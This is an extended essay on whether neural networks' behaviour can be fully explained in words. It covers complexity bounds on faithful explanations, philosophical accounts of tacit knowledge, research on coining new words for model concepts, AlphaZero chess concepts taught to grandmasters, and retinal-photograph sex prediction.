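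Suzuki and Wang argue that proving no short explanation exists also rules out long explanations that are regular enough for people to understand, because a regular text has a short equivalent. For example, "01" written a million times can be shortened to "write 01 a million times."

They argue that complete faithfulness is the condition that must be dropped, because users can't simplify the world, won't accept a bad model, and need explanations they can read. They recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and that governments write AI rules on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

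### Putting numbers into the inequality

The strength of this conclusion depends on how large C(y|x) can be. A program can always contain the output and print it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of the output plus a constant.

A model that answers "yes" or "no" to loan applications has a one-bit output. The right-hand side of the inequality, a small number plus the negative constant *c*, is then almost certainly less than zero, so even an empty explanation would satisfy it. The theorem therefore sets no useful minimum length for explanations of the decisions that people most often want explained, such as a loan, a diagnosis or a refusal.

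The definition of complete faithfulness is also weaker than it sounds when applied to one prompt at a time. If the loan model is deterministic, "The answer to this application is no" specifies the probability of every output, so it counts as a completely faithful explanation even though it gives no cause. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the definition requires behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness.

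For a longer output, suppose that *y* has 10,000 bits and no shorter description even for someone who has the prompt. Suppose also that the model predicts it well, so that only 2,000 bits remain uncertain. Ignoring *c*, the inequality becomes

2,000 + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ 10,000

The logarithmic term is about 26 bits, so L|e| must be at least about 7,970 bits. At 7 bits per character, the explanation needs about 1,140 characters, or some 200 words, which a person can read in about a minute. It is shorter than the output, which would fill about 1,430 characters. Allowing for *c* would make the minimum lower.

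The 8,000 bits the explanation must supply are knowledge that the model has and the receiver lacks. If the prompt asks for the telephone numbers of everyone in a village, and the model has memorised them, a text that lets the receiver predict the output must contain most of the numbers but needn't describe how the model stores or retrieves them.

Arbitrary facts make explanations long. Like the telephone numbers, they are definite, but nobody could work them out from the question. Randomness in the environment doesn't have this effect. If the right output depends on a coin toss, even the best model stays uncertain about it, and the first term of the inequality accounts for that uncertainty. Suzuki and Wang point out that if one replaces C(y|x) with entropy, the standard measure of randomness, the inequality implies nothing about the length of explanations.

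Whether the world is complex enough for this to matter is an empirical question. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can compute the average complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesize that it is high for language, since text generation worked poorly until models became very large.

The argument is much stronger for a whole network. Suppose a model correctly answers a million yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given town's population is even, and the answers follow no pattern. A text from which a reader could work out all the answers must contain nearly a million bits, which is about 143,000 characters, or a short book. Explaining a language model that can discuss law, chemistry and the history of most countries would take a far longer text.

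The minimum length also rises if the explanation must cover the internal computation. Suzuki and Wang allow for this by counting the model's internal numbers as part of its output. For a 50-token prompt and a model with 32 layers, the activations between layers come to about 105 million bits, so the minimum that the theorem can prove is no longer limited to such a low value. But this is the length of an explanation from which the reader could work out every activation, and someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" rarely wants that.

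### Knowledge that does not compress

The idea that the world's arbitrary facts make networks hard to describe predates these theorems. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) begin *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by saying that a researcher can define an image-recognition network and how it learns in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand. After training, they say, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

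Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing Go well, although people have spent centuries trying to write one. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the rules of good play are "heavy-tailed", meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still contain a lot of useful information. A player who relied on one of the existing summaries of Go would therefore lose.

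Recognising objects may be similar. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. They know as much about thousands of other kinds of object, and none of it follows from general principles. At the time, attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, still far too many to read. Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with a gas, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of countless atoms. Such a summary works because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. They recommend studying how such systems learn instead.

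Go is an awkward example for this argument when it is stated in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. A program can learn Go by playing only against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. The rules of the game, the training code and the starting point of the random-number generator then determine every weight, and together they might fill a few dozen pages. So the trained network has a fairly short complete description. But to learn anything from it about a particular move, a reader would have to carry out the whole training run. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their own work. A readable explanation has to be both short and quick to use, and the second requirement may be much of what makes a Go network hard to explain.

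Lillicrap and Kording grant that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet and find an intermediate language that describes such networks compactly. There has been some progress since, such as Bushnaq and colleagues' work on a small language model. But the argument about balloons doesn't depend on the tools, because if a network has learned a million unrelated facts, a complete account of what it has learned must list them.

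The explanation of a single answer can be short even if a full description of the network is too long to read. A telephone directory may contain a million numbers that nobody can compress, but "she looked up the name and dialed the number beside it" explains any call made with it. When Claude answered "Austin", it used the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Everything it knew about balloons could have been different without changing the answer, so that knowledge isn't a causal reason and doesn't belong in the explanation.

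Rao proves a modest version of this point. At any given level of complexity, the best explanation of a network's behaviour near one input is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of its behaviour everywhere, because an explanation that works everywhere also works near that input. The theorem doesn't show how much easier the local task is. It seems to be far easier in the Dallas example, but it may not be for a Go network's choice between two good moves, if that choice depends on thousands of small considerations and no handful of them settles it. The heavy tail would then appear within a single output, and a short explanation could name only the largest considerations and estimate how much of the decision they account for. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin treats such gaps in explanations as a reason to use simpler models for high-stakes decisions, but the gaps will vary between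 outputs, and only experiments on the network can show how large they are.

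## The view that some knowledge cannot be put into words

A Go player who weighed thousands of small considerations would need a very long time to list them. Some philosophers think no list, however long, would contain what she knows. Michael Polanyi (1962) argued for this view in *Tacit Knowing*, writing that people can know more than they can tell. He called knowledge tacit when it guides what people do but they cannot put it into words, or cannot do so fully. Other philosophers have given different reasons why some knowledge is not put into words, and only some of these would prevent anyone from describing what a neural network does.

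### Polanyi's bicycle and face

Polanyi wrote that he knew how to ride a bicycle, but that this did not mean he could tell anyone how he kept his balance. He also pointed out that people can pick out a face they know from a million others, but usually cannot say how they do it.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone who recognises a friend relies on the shape of the nose, the distance between the eyes and much else, but she attends to the whole face. Her awareness of the parts is "subsidiary" and her awareness of the whole is "focal". In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, he called the parts the proximal term and the whole the distal term, and used "tacit knowing" for the act that joins them. People can describe what they attend to focally. If she turns her attention to the nose, she can describe it, but she is no longer using it to see her friend, which is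 why Polanyi said that focusing wholly on a part destroys its meaning.

This is a limit on one person at one moment. Nobody can rely on the particulars and examine them at the same time, but a second person could examine them, and so could the first person later with a photograph. He knew this perfectly well. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the rule that cyclists follow. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers to that side, which takes her round a curve. In a simplified version of the physics, the radius *r* of the curve she needs depends on her speed *v*, her angle of lean θ and the acceleration due to gravity *g*:

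1/r = g tan θ / v²

A cyclist leaning at 5 degrees needs to follow a curve with a radius of about 19 metres at 4 metres per second, and about 75 metres at 8 metres per second. Few cyclists know this rule relating lean, speed and radius, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. So a sentence can state why the bicycle stays up without passing on the skill, and much of the later debate is about how to understand this difference.

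He made a similar concession about faces. The police had begun to show witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features to assemble into a likeness. He granted that this let witnesses communicate much of what they knew, but said they still could not say how they matched the pictures to the face they remembered.

### Witnesses who describe a face

Describing a face might interfere with recognising it as a whole, if describing it means attending to its parts. In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published experiments that seemed to show this interference, which is known as verbal overshadowing. Participants watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others did an unrelated writing task. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, those who had described him succeeded less often, by 25 percentage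 points in one experiment.

Later studies tended to find a smaller effect, so Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the work on a large scale in *Registered Replication Report*, using the original video and photographs. They fixed their methods in advance with Schooler's help. By mistake, the first protocol had participants write their descriptions straight after the video instead of just before the line-up. Of the 31 laboratories that followed it, 22 then ran a second study with the intended timing. The table gives the drop in correct identifications, in percentage points, compared with people who did an unrelated writing task. That comparison group listed American states and their capitals in 1990, and countries and their capitals in 2014.

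| When participants described the robber | Drop in 1990 | Drop in 2014 | 95 per cent interval for 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, with a delay before the line-up | 22 | 4.0 | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| After a 20-minute delay, just before the line-up | 25 | 16.3 | 12.1 to 20.5 |

The effect is therefore real, and large when the description comes just before the line-up, but its cause is less clear. Among participants who failed to identify the robber, those who had described him were more likely to answer "not present", while those who had not were more likely to choose a wrong face. Alogna and colleagues point out that describing him may have distorted people's memories or just made them more reluctant to choose.

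Even if memory is responsible, the experiment shows only that describing a face can disturb the describer's knowledge of it, not that nobody could describe the face well enough. This risk also applies only to people describing what they themselves know, since describing a network doesn't change its weights.

### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) attacked the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering some truths about what to do and then acting on them. He called its defenders intellectualists.

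1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers, intelligently, some truth about how to do it.
2. Considering a truth is itself an act, which people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So to consider the truth intelligently, the person must first have considered another truth, about how to consider the first one, and so on without end.
4. Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently, just as nobody could borrow money if nobody had any.
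5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

A related argument is that knowing a truth isn't enough to know how to use it. In one example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because he can't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about how to apply the others wouldn't help, because he would need to know how to apply that one too.

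Ryle found the same pattern in a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it but still doesn't see the connection. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference, not knowing an extra fact.

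On this account, an expert can tell a novice every truth she knows about chess and the novice can still lack her ability, because an ability isn't something a sentence could state. But Ryle wrote that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. His argument therefore does not support the idea that the causes of skilled behaviour cannot be put into words.

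To work out a Go network's moves from a complete explanation, a reader has to know how to use the explanation, and no explanation can supply all of that know-how.

### A truth, thought of in a practical way

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, defended intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They argued that the regress never starts, because people can use what they know without considering it. For example, someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the handle opens the door without stating it to herself. On this view, the first premise of the regress is stronger than intellectualism requires.

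Philosophers disagree about whether this answers Ryle and how to reconstruct his argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends him, arguing that he was attacking a claim about acts of considering, and that replacing these acts with hidden mental states assumes a picture of the mind that he rejected from the start.

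Stanley and Williamson also gave a positive account of knowing how. Knowing where the keys are means knowing, of some place, that the keys are there. In the same way, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. This seems to make knowing how too easy to acquire. Hannah, who has never ridden, watches John ride past, and a friend truthfully tells her, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." She now knows that John's way of riding is a way for her to ride, but she would still fall off if she tried.

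They replied that Hannah must also think of this way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation". To show that how someone thinks of a fact can matter, they described a man who looks in a mirror, mistakes it for a window, and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. He believes that *that man's* trousers are burning. He won't reach for water to douse himself until he thinks that *his own* trousers are burning, although both thoughts are about the same trousers. Knowing how to ride would likewise involve thinking of a familiar truth in a way that leads to action.

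Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because it seems possible to know any such truth without knowing how to do the activity. Other critics find the idea of a practical way of thinking obscure. This worry is fair, because unless someone can say what this way of thinking involves besides being able to ride, it looks like a new name for the ability. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes the 2001 paper as highly contested and as the start of a debate with several positions on each side.

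This debate matters less than one might expect to the question of what people can tell, because on either account Hannah may already have all the facts. If Stanley and Williamson are right, her friend told her the truth that cyclists know by pointing and saying a short sentence, but could not make her think of it in the practical way. If Ryle is right, Hannah lacks an ability. Someone who asks why a model answered "Austin" wants facts and is not trying to acquire the model's skill at completing sentences.

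### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that "tacit" covered several things that philosophers should separate. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes his complaint that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is". Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, classifies tacit knowledge by why it is not put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. It stays untold because of how people relate to one another. They may not know how to tell it or, as the blog Commoncog adds in its summary, they may not want to. For example, a cook may keep a recipe secret, or leave out a step because she doesn't realize that others do it differently. The obstacles to making such knowledge explicit are a lack of time, a lack of trust, and not knowing what the listener needs to be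 told.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body. Collins held that the physics of balancing can be stated in full, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use it while riding. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that a rider might be able to follow written rules. Engineers have built robots that balance bicycles with programmed rules, so in this case the description is enough for a rider that can compute quickly.

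The third kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a society, and its members acquire it by taking part. Riding a bicycle in traffic draws on it, because the rider must understand what drivers expect of her, which varies by place and changes over time. Collins thought it the hardest kind to make explicit. The social theorist Stephen Turner disputes the category in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013). He argues that the evidence for it involves only interactions between individuals, and that Collins confuses what is social with what is collective. If Turner is right, there may be no separate collective knowledge to put into words, because there are only many individuals who have adjusted to each other.

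Language models may lack some knowledge of this third kind. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne about how scientists decide which papers to take seriously. These judgements, they argue, rest on tacit knowledge that forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and language models can't currently reach it. That would limit what the models know, but it wouldn't affect whether someone can describe the knowledge they do have.

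Somatic tacit knowledge is the closest comparison for describing a network. People can write down how the model that adds modulo 113 works, but no one could use its five circles to do mental arithmetic quickly. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects the comparison with slow calculation, arguing that the structure of tacit knowledge makes it impossible to write down, even with better recording tools and more computing power. That claim is too strong for networks as it stands, because anyone with access can write down all the weights and the arithmetic. It could still be true of rules that people would recognise as rules, but showing this would take evidence about networks, because the nature of skill doesn't guarantee it.

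### More shades than names

Perception gives a different reason for thinking that some knowledge cannot be put into words. English has eleven basic colour words, while estimates of how many colours people can tell apart run into the millions. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. Christopher Peacocke developed the idea that experience represents shades, shapes and distances more finely than the perceiver's concepts do.

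Diana Raffman added an argument based on the limits of memory. Someone comparing two neighbouring paint samples can see that they differ, but if she sees one of them on its own a little later, she can't say which it is. Inventing a name for every shade wouldn't help her, because she couldn't learn to apply the names.

John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a shade of color can express exactly what she sees by saying "that shade". The phrase is as precise as her experience, because the sample determines which shade she means. McDowell added that she must be able to remember the shade at least briefly after the sample is gone, since otherwise she would not have a concept of it. Raffman's argument casts doubt on whether she can always do this, because some differences between shades may be too fine to remember even for a short time.

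The reply also requires the listener to see the sample, so someone has to supply it along with the words. If a customer telephones a paint shop and says "I want that shade", the shop learns nothing about the colour.

An instrument can specify a colour with three measurements, and seven digits would be enough to give each of ten million shades its own label. A paint shop can mix the colour from the measurements without seeing a sample. The measurements specify the shade even though a customer who reads them won't know what it looks like, which is a limit on what she can recognise. Fine differences between shades are therefore an obstacle to stating a colour only if natural language is restricted to everyday words and excludes the mathematics found in textbooks.

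How much an explanation loses by leaving out fine detail depends on whether that detail affected the outcome. The exact shade of a red light isn't a causal reason for a driver's stopping, because she would have stopped at any nearby red. But when a restorer rejects a pigment because it is very slightly too warm for the painting, the exact shade does decide the outcome, and "it was too warm" gives the direction of the mismatch but not its size. Similarly, when someone describes an activation approximately in words, the loss depends on whether the omitted detail affected the network's output.

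### Rules the speaker cannot state and a theorist can

Polanyi's cyclist knows that she is balancing, but other processes guide people's judgements without their being aware of it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls the states involved subdoxastic, from the Greek for "belief", because they help cause beliefs without being beliefs.

His first example is grammar. A speaker with no training in linguistics hears a new sentence and judges at once that it is grammatical. She can't say how she could tell, although her judgment presumably relies on a complicated store of grammatical information. His second example is depth perception. In experiments by Béla Julesz, people looked at two identical patterns of random dots, one with each eye, and saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The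 viewers' visual systems had measured the difference between the two images, but the viewers could report only the depth.

Stich's third example comes from experiments in which men judged two nearly identical photographs of the same woman. They found her more attractive in the one where the experimenter, Eckhard Hess, had enlarged her pupils, and most could not point to any difference between the two. (People in such situations often do give reasons, and the reasons can be wrong.)

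Stich identifies two features that beliefs have and these states lack. The first is access, meaning that people who believe something can ordinarily say so when asked. The second is that beliefs combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose a speaker believes that if English has a certain grammatical rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. Her brain may store that rule and use it in every conversation, but she won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule isn't available to the rest of her thinking. The pupils are a borderline case for access, since some of the men might have noticed them if asked. Stich thinks asking would create a new belief rather than uncover an old one.

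If the speaker can't state the rule, what makes it true that she follows that rule and not another that fits her behaviour equally well? The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this objection to Chomsky. Evans answered it in 1981 with an imaginary language of ten names and ten predicates, which together make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words and a rule for combining them. They understand the same sentences in the same way, so you couldn't tell them apart from ordinary conversation.

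An injury could reveal the difference between the two speakers. If it destroys the second speaker's grasp of one name, she loses all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first speaker could lose one sentence and keep the other nine. On this view, tacit knowledge of the rules consists in a causal structure in which one state in the speaker is responsible for her understanding of all the sentences with that name. Martin Davies developed the account in the 1980s and applied it to neural networks in 1990.

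With this kind of tacit knowledge, the speaker cannot state the rule, but a theorist can, and can find evidence for it by seeing which abilities are gained and lost together. The person who has the knowledge has no special authority about what the rule is. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is an example. When asked how it added, the model described the method taught in school, but researchers who examined it found the two paths it had actually used.

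### Whether language models have tacit knowledge

Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his three conditions. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can meet them. She illustrates the conditions with a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

The first condition, semantic description, requires the network's inputs and outputs to mean something, as sentences about landmarks do. The second and most important, causal systematicity, requires all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower to lead to "Paris" through one shared mechanism, which Davies called a causal common factor. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition even if it gave the same answers. The third is syntactic structure, by which Davies meant that inputs with a common meaning must share some physical property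 that sends them to the shared mechanism.

Davies believed that networks failed the third condition because they represent the same thing differently in different contexts. The pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from the pattern in "drinking coffee", so no single property picks out every input about coffee. Budding proposes a weaker condition: inputs with similar meanings need only have similar representations. She argues that language models meet this condition because their embeddings place words with related meanings close together.

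Her opponents could say that she weakened the condition so that her candidate would meet it. But a transformer may meet the original condition for single words, because the first list of numbers it looks up for the token "coffee" is the same in both phrases. The differences Davies had in mind appear only in later layers. The weaker condition is needed for paraphrases that share no content words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest iron landmark in France".

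For causal systematicity, Budding relies on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a model's activations until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to feed-forward steps in the middle layers. They then edited the weights of one such step so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases of the original sentence and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts. If the model had stored each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one of them.

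Budding calls this evidence preliminary and lists several problems. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts, possibly because the same parts of a network contribute to many computations. A fact may also be spread over several layers. The most serious problem is that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the first method had located the fact, as Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the original fact at the edited step. The experiments also used an early model, GPT-J.

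Later work gives her a better example. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature that combines a 6 and a 9 helped produce both the answer to an explicit sum and the year in a journal citation. The same internal cause operated on inputs that looked quite different, which is what Davies asked for.

Some philosophers object to the word "knowledge". Knowing that Paris is the capital of France ordinarily requires a concept of France, and Budding accepts that structures of Davies's kind may not amount to having concepts or beliefs. Goddu, Noë and Thompson go further in *LLMs don’t know anything*, a reply to researchers who credit language models with knowledge. They object to treating the models as agents at all. Even if they are right, what an explanation must include would not change, because the shared mechanism would still cause the answer whether or not it counted as knowledge.

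Budding also separates two senses in which a rule inside a network could be tacit. In the first, nobody can read the rule off the weights, but researchers can find and describe it with enough work. The feature for 6 and 9 was tacit in this sense until researchers found and described it. In the second, a structure guides the network's behaviour, but no one could say what it means, even in principle. The arguments about skill do not show that networks contain structures of the second kind. Budding adds that whether a structure can be described depends partly on the concepts the describer has, since a technical vocabulary may describe a structure that everyday vocabulary cannot.

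## The view that human vocabulary lacks the network's concepts

For centuries, doctors blamed malaria on the bad air of marshes. They were right that people near marshes fell ill more often, but they didn't know that mosquitoes were carrying a parasite. A neural network may likewise sort its inputs by distinctions that people don't draw. A description in existing words would then use the nearest human category, and would be false for inputs that the network classifies differently.

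The doctors knew all the words in "a tiny animal that mosquitoes carry from one person's blood to another's", so their language could express the idea, but they had no reason to put the words together. The view that networks use concepts people lack is therefore compatible with Katz's principle that every language has a sentence for every proposition. People who hold this view usually expect language to grow.

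### The case for coining words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and expect even those that seem shared to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was favourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his co-authors would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine. Researchers who see the ordinary word may assume they know what the unit does, and the subscript reminds them that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has found yet.

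A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely apply, while "thing" conveys almost nothing because it applies to everything. Useful words also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues largely grant the objection that a longer description in existing words would do just as well. They accept that such a description may exist for any concept, though it could be long and cumbersome, and answer that people who had to describe a house without the word "house" every time could hardly communicate. So despite the paper's title, this part of the argument is about length and convenience, not about what words can express. A short word also helps only those who know what it stands for, so if only a machine has the concept, someone must first work out what the concept is.

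They tried the idea on Gemma, a small open model from Google. They added a new token to its vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding, so the model behaves as before when the word is absent. They coined one word to elicit more varied answers. Without this word, when Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right one. Forty random guesses would have a more than 99 per cent chance. Adding the word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

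Another word was meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people, rather than a human wish to the model. The researchers trained it on the answers that Gemma scored highest and lowest, so that it would stand for whatever Gemma counts as good. Requests for an "extremely good" answer in this sense produced answers that Gemma scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. People still had to read the answers and judge for themselves what the word meant. In the published example, a request for a tiramisu recipe, the good answer was effusive and the bad one was a refusal.

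### Asking a model to define a coined word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its new words meant. They chose seven concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers, and collected 2,100 example answers for each. The prompts ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap. None of the examples described the word. Yet Gemma's definition of the word trained on wrong answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

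A definition can sound right and still be invented. The researchers therefore put the definition in the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the model's answers changed in the same way, which they call plug-in evaluation. The score is

share of the gap closed = (result with the prompt − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

The long definitions in the table are summaries, which a stronger model wrote from Gemma's replies to twelve questions about each word.

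| What the examples had in common | Coined word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Great length | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, then, ordinary English worked nearly as well as the trained word. A lack of vocabulary can't explain the clearest failure, which involves the word "like", because "uses the word 'like' very often" is a perfectly good definition. The model had learned the habit without being able to report it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had with addition. The problem with the wrong-answer word was different. Its definition included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, among other things, and a judge rated the resulting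 answers more wrong than the training examples. A definition can therefore have a strong effect without meaning the same as the word.

Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the training examples. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People can easily name the concept, brevity, but the models took "lack" to mean it, which no English speaker would guess. Plug-in evaluation can't rule out the same problem in longer definitions, because it measures how a text affects a model, not what a person would learn from reading it.

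The researchers had already named all seven concepts in English, so these results don't show whether a model could define a concept that people lack. In a later experiment that came closer to testing this, they trained a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer, a property few people could recognise by reading. Gemma's answers met this condition 67 per cent of the time when it was prompted with the word and 28 per cent when it was given a few examples instead. This is good evidence that Gemma could use the word, but using it didn't require anyone to say what such answers have in common.

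### Teaching AlphaZero's plans to grandmasters

Chess is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, since programs play it far better than anyone alive. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for them in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play it preferred and a line it judged worse. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations such that

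v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. Of the directions that satisfied this, they sought one that used as few of the activation's numbers as possible. Such a direction is their candidate for a concept behind the plan.

Most candidates were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tested whether another player could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20 per cent of the relevant positions. They trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions found in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's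 games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if this novelty score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. A concept counts as "novel" here if human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, contain less of it than AlphaZero's own games do. Chess players might still be able to describe it.

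Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one gave them a label or an explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

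The players' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and point out that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may have learned to expect counterintuitive moves. The study had no untaught group for comparison, so the scores can't show whether the players improved for these reasons or because they learned the concepts.

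The researchers deliberately avoided language, so their method produces no written description of a concept. They add that a truly novel concept may need a new term. They tried to describe some concepts in words, for example as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warned that such labels oversimplify. The grandmasters could point to a concept but had no name for it.

Yet the reasons for individual moves could be put into words quite easily. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which tempts Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This looks like a wasted move. But several moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. White is better with the pawn on h6 and lost without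 it. Comparing the two positions is an intervention, so this explanation gives a causal reason, and it does so in vocabulary that any club player knows. But nobody could state what this puzzle had in common with the others that the same direction picked out. A missing concept may therefore limit a general account of a network more than it limits the explanation of one output.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

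In an older case, people had a word for the distinction the network drew but couldn't see it themselves. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time, while eye specialists do no better than chance.

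To find out what the network was using, the researchers made heat maps, which mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But they made these maps from separate, smaller networks, so the maps are weak evidence about the network that scored 97 per cent. Later maps don't always highlight the same regions. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that, in patients with diabetic eye disease, the maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the disc and outer blood vessels in men.

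Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, went further by using visualisations only as a source of guesses. They trained their own network, studied visualisations of it, and listed 14 differences that might exist between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up in a new set of photographs, and five of those held up again in another. In men, the blood vessels were longer, had more nodes and branches, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, while the area around the optic disc was darker. After brief training on these features, 26 ophthalmologists who had done no better than chance improved greatly.

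A network's success led people to differences that can be described in plain English. However, the tests in new photographs confirmed only that the differences exist in eyes, not that the network uses them. To show that the darker area was a causal reason for the network's answers, someone would have to lighten that area in photographs of men and see whether its answers changed.

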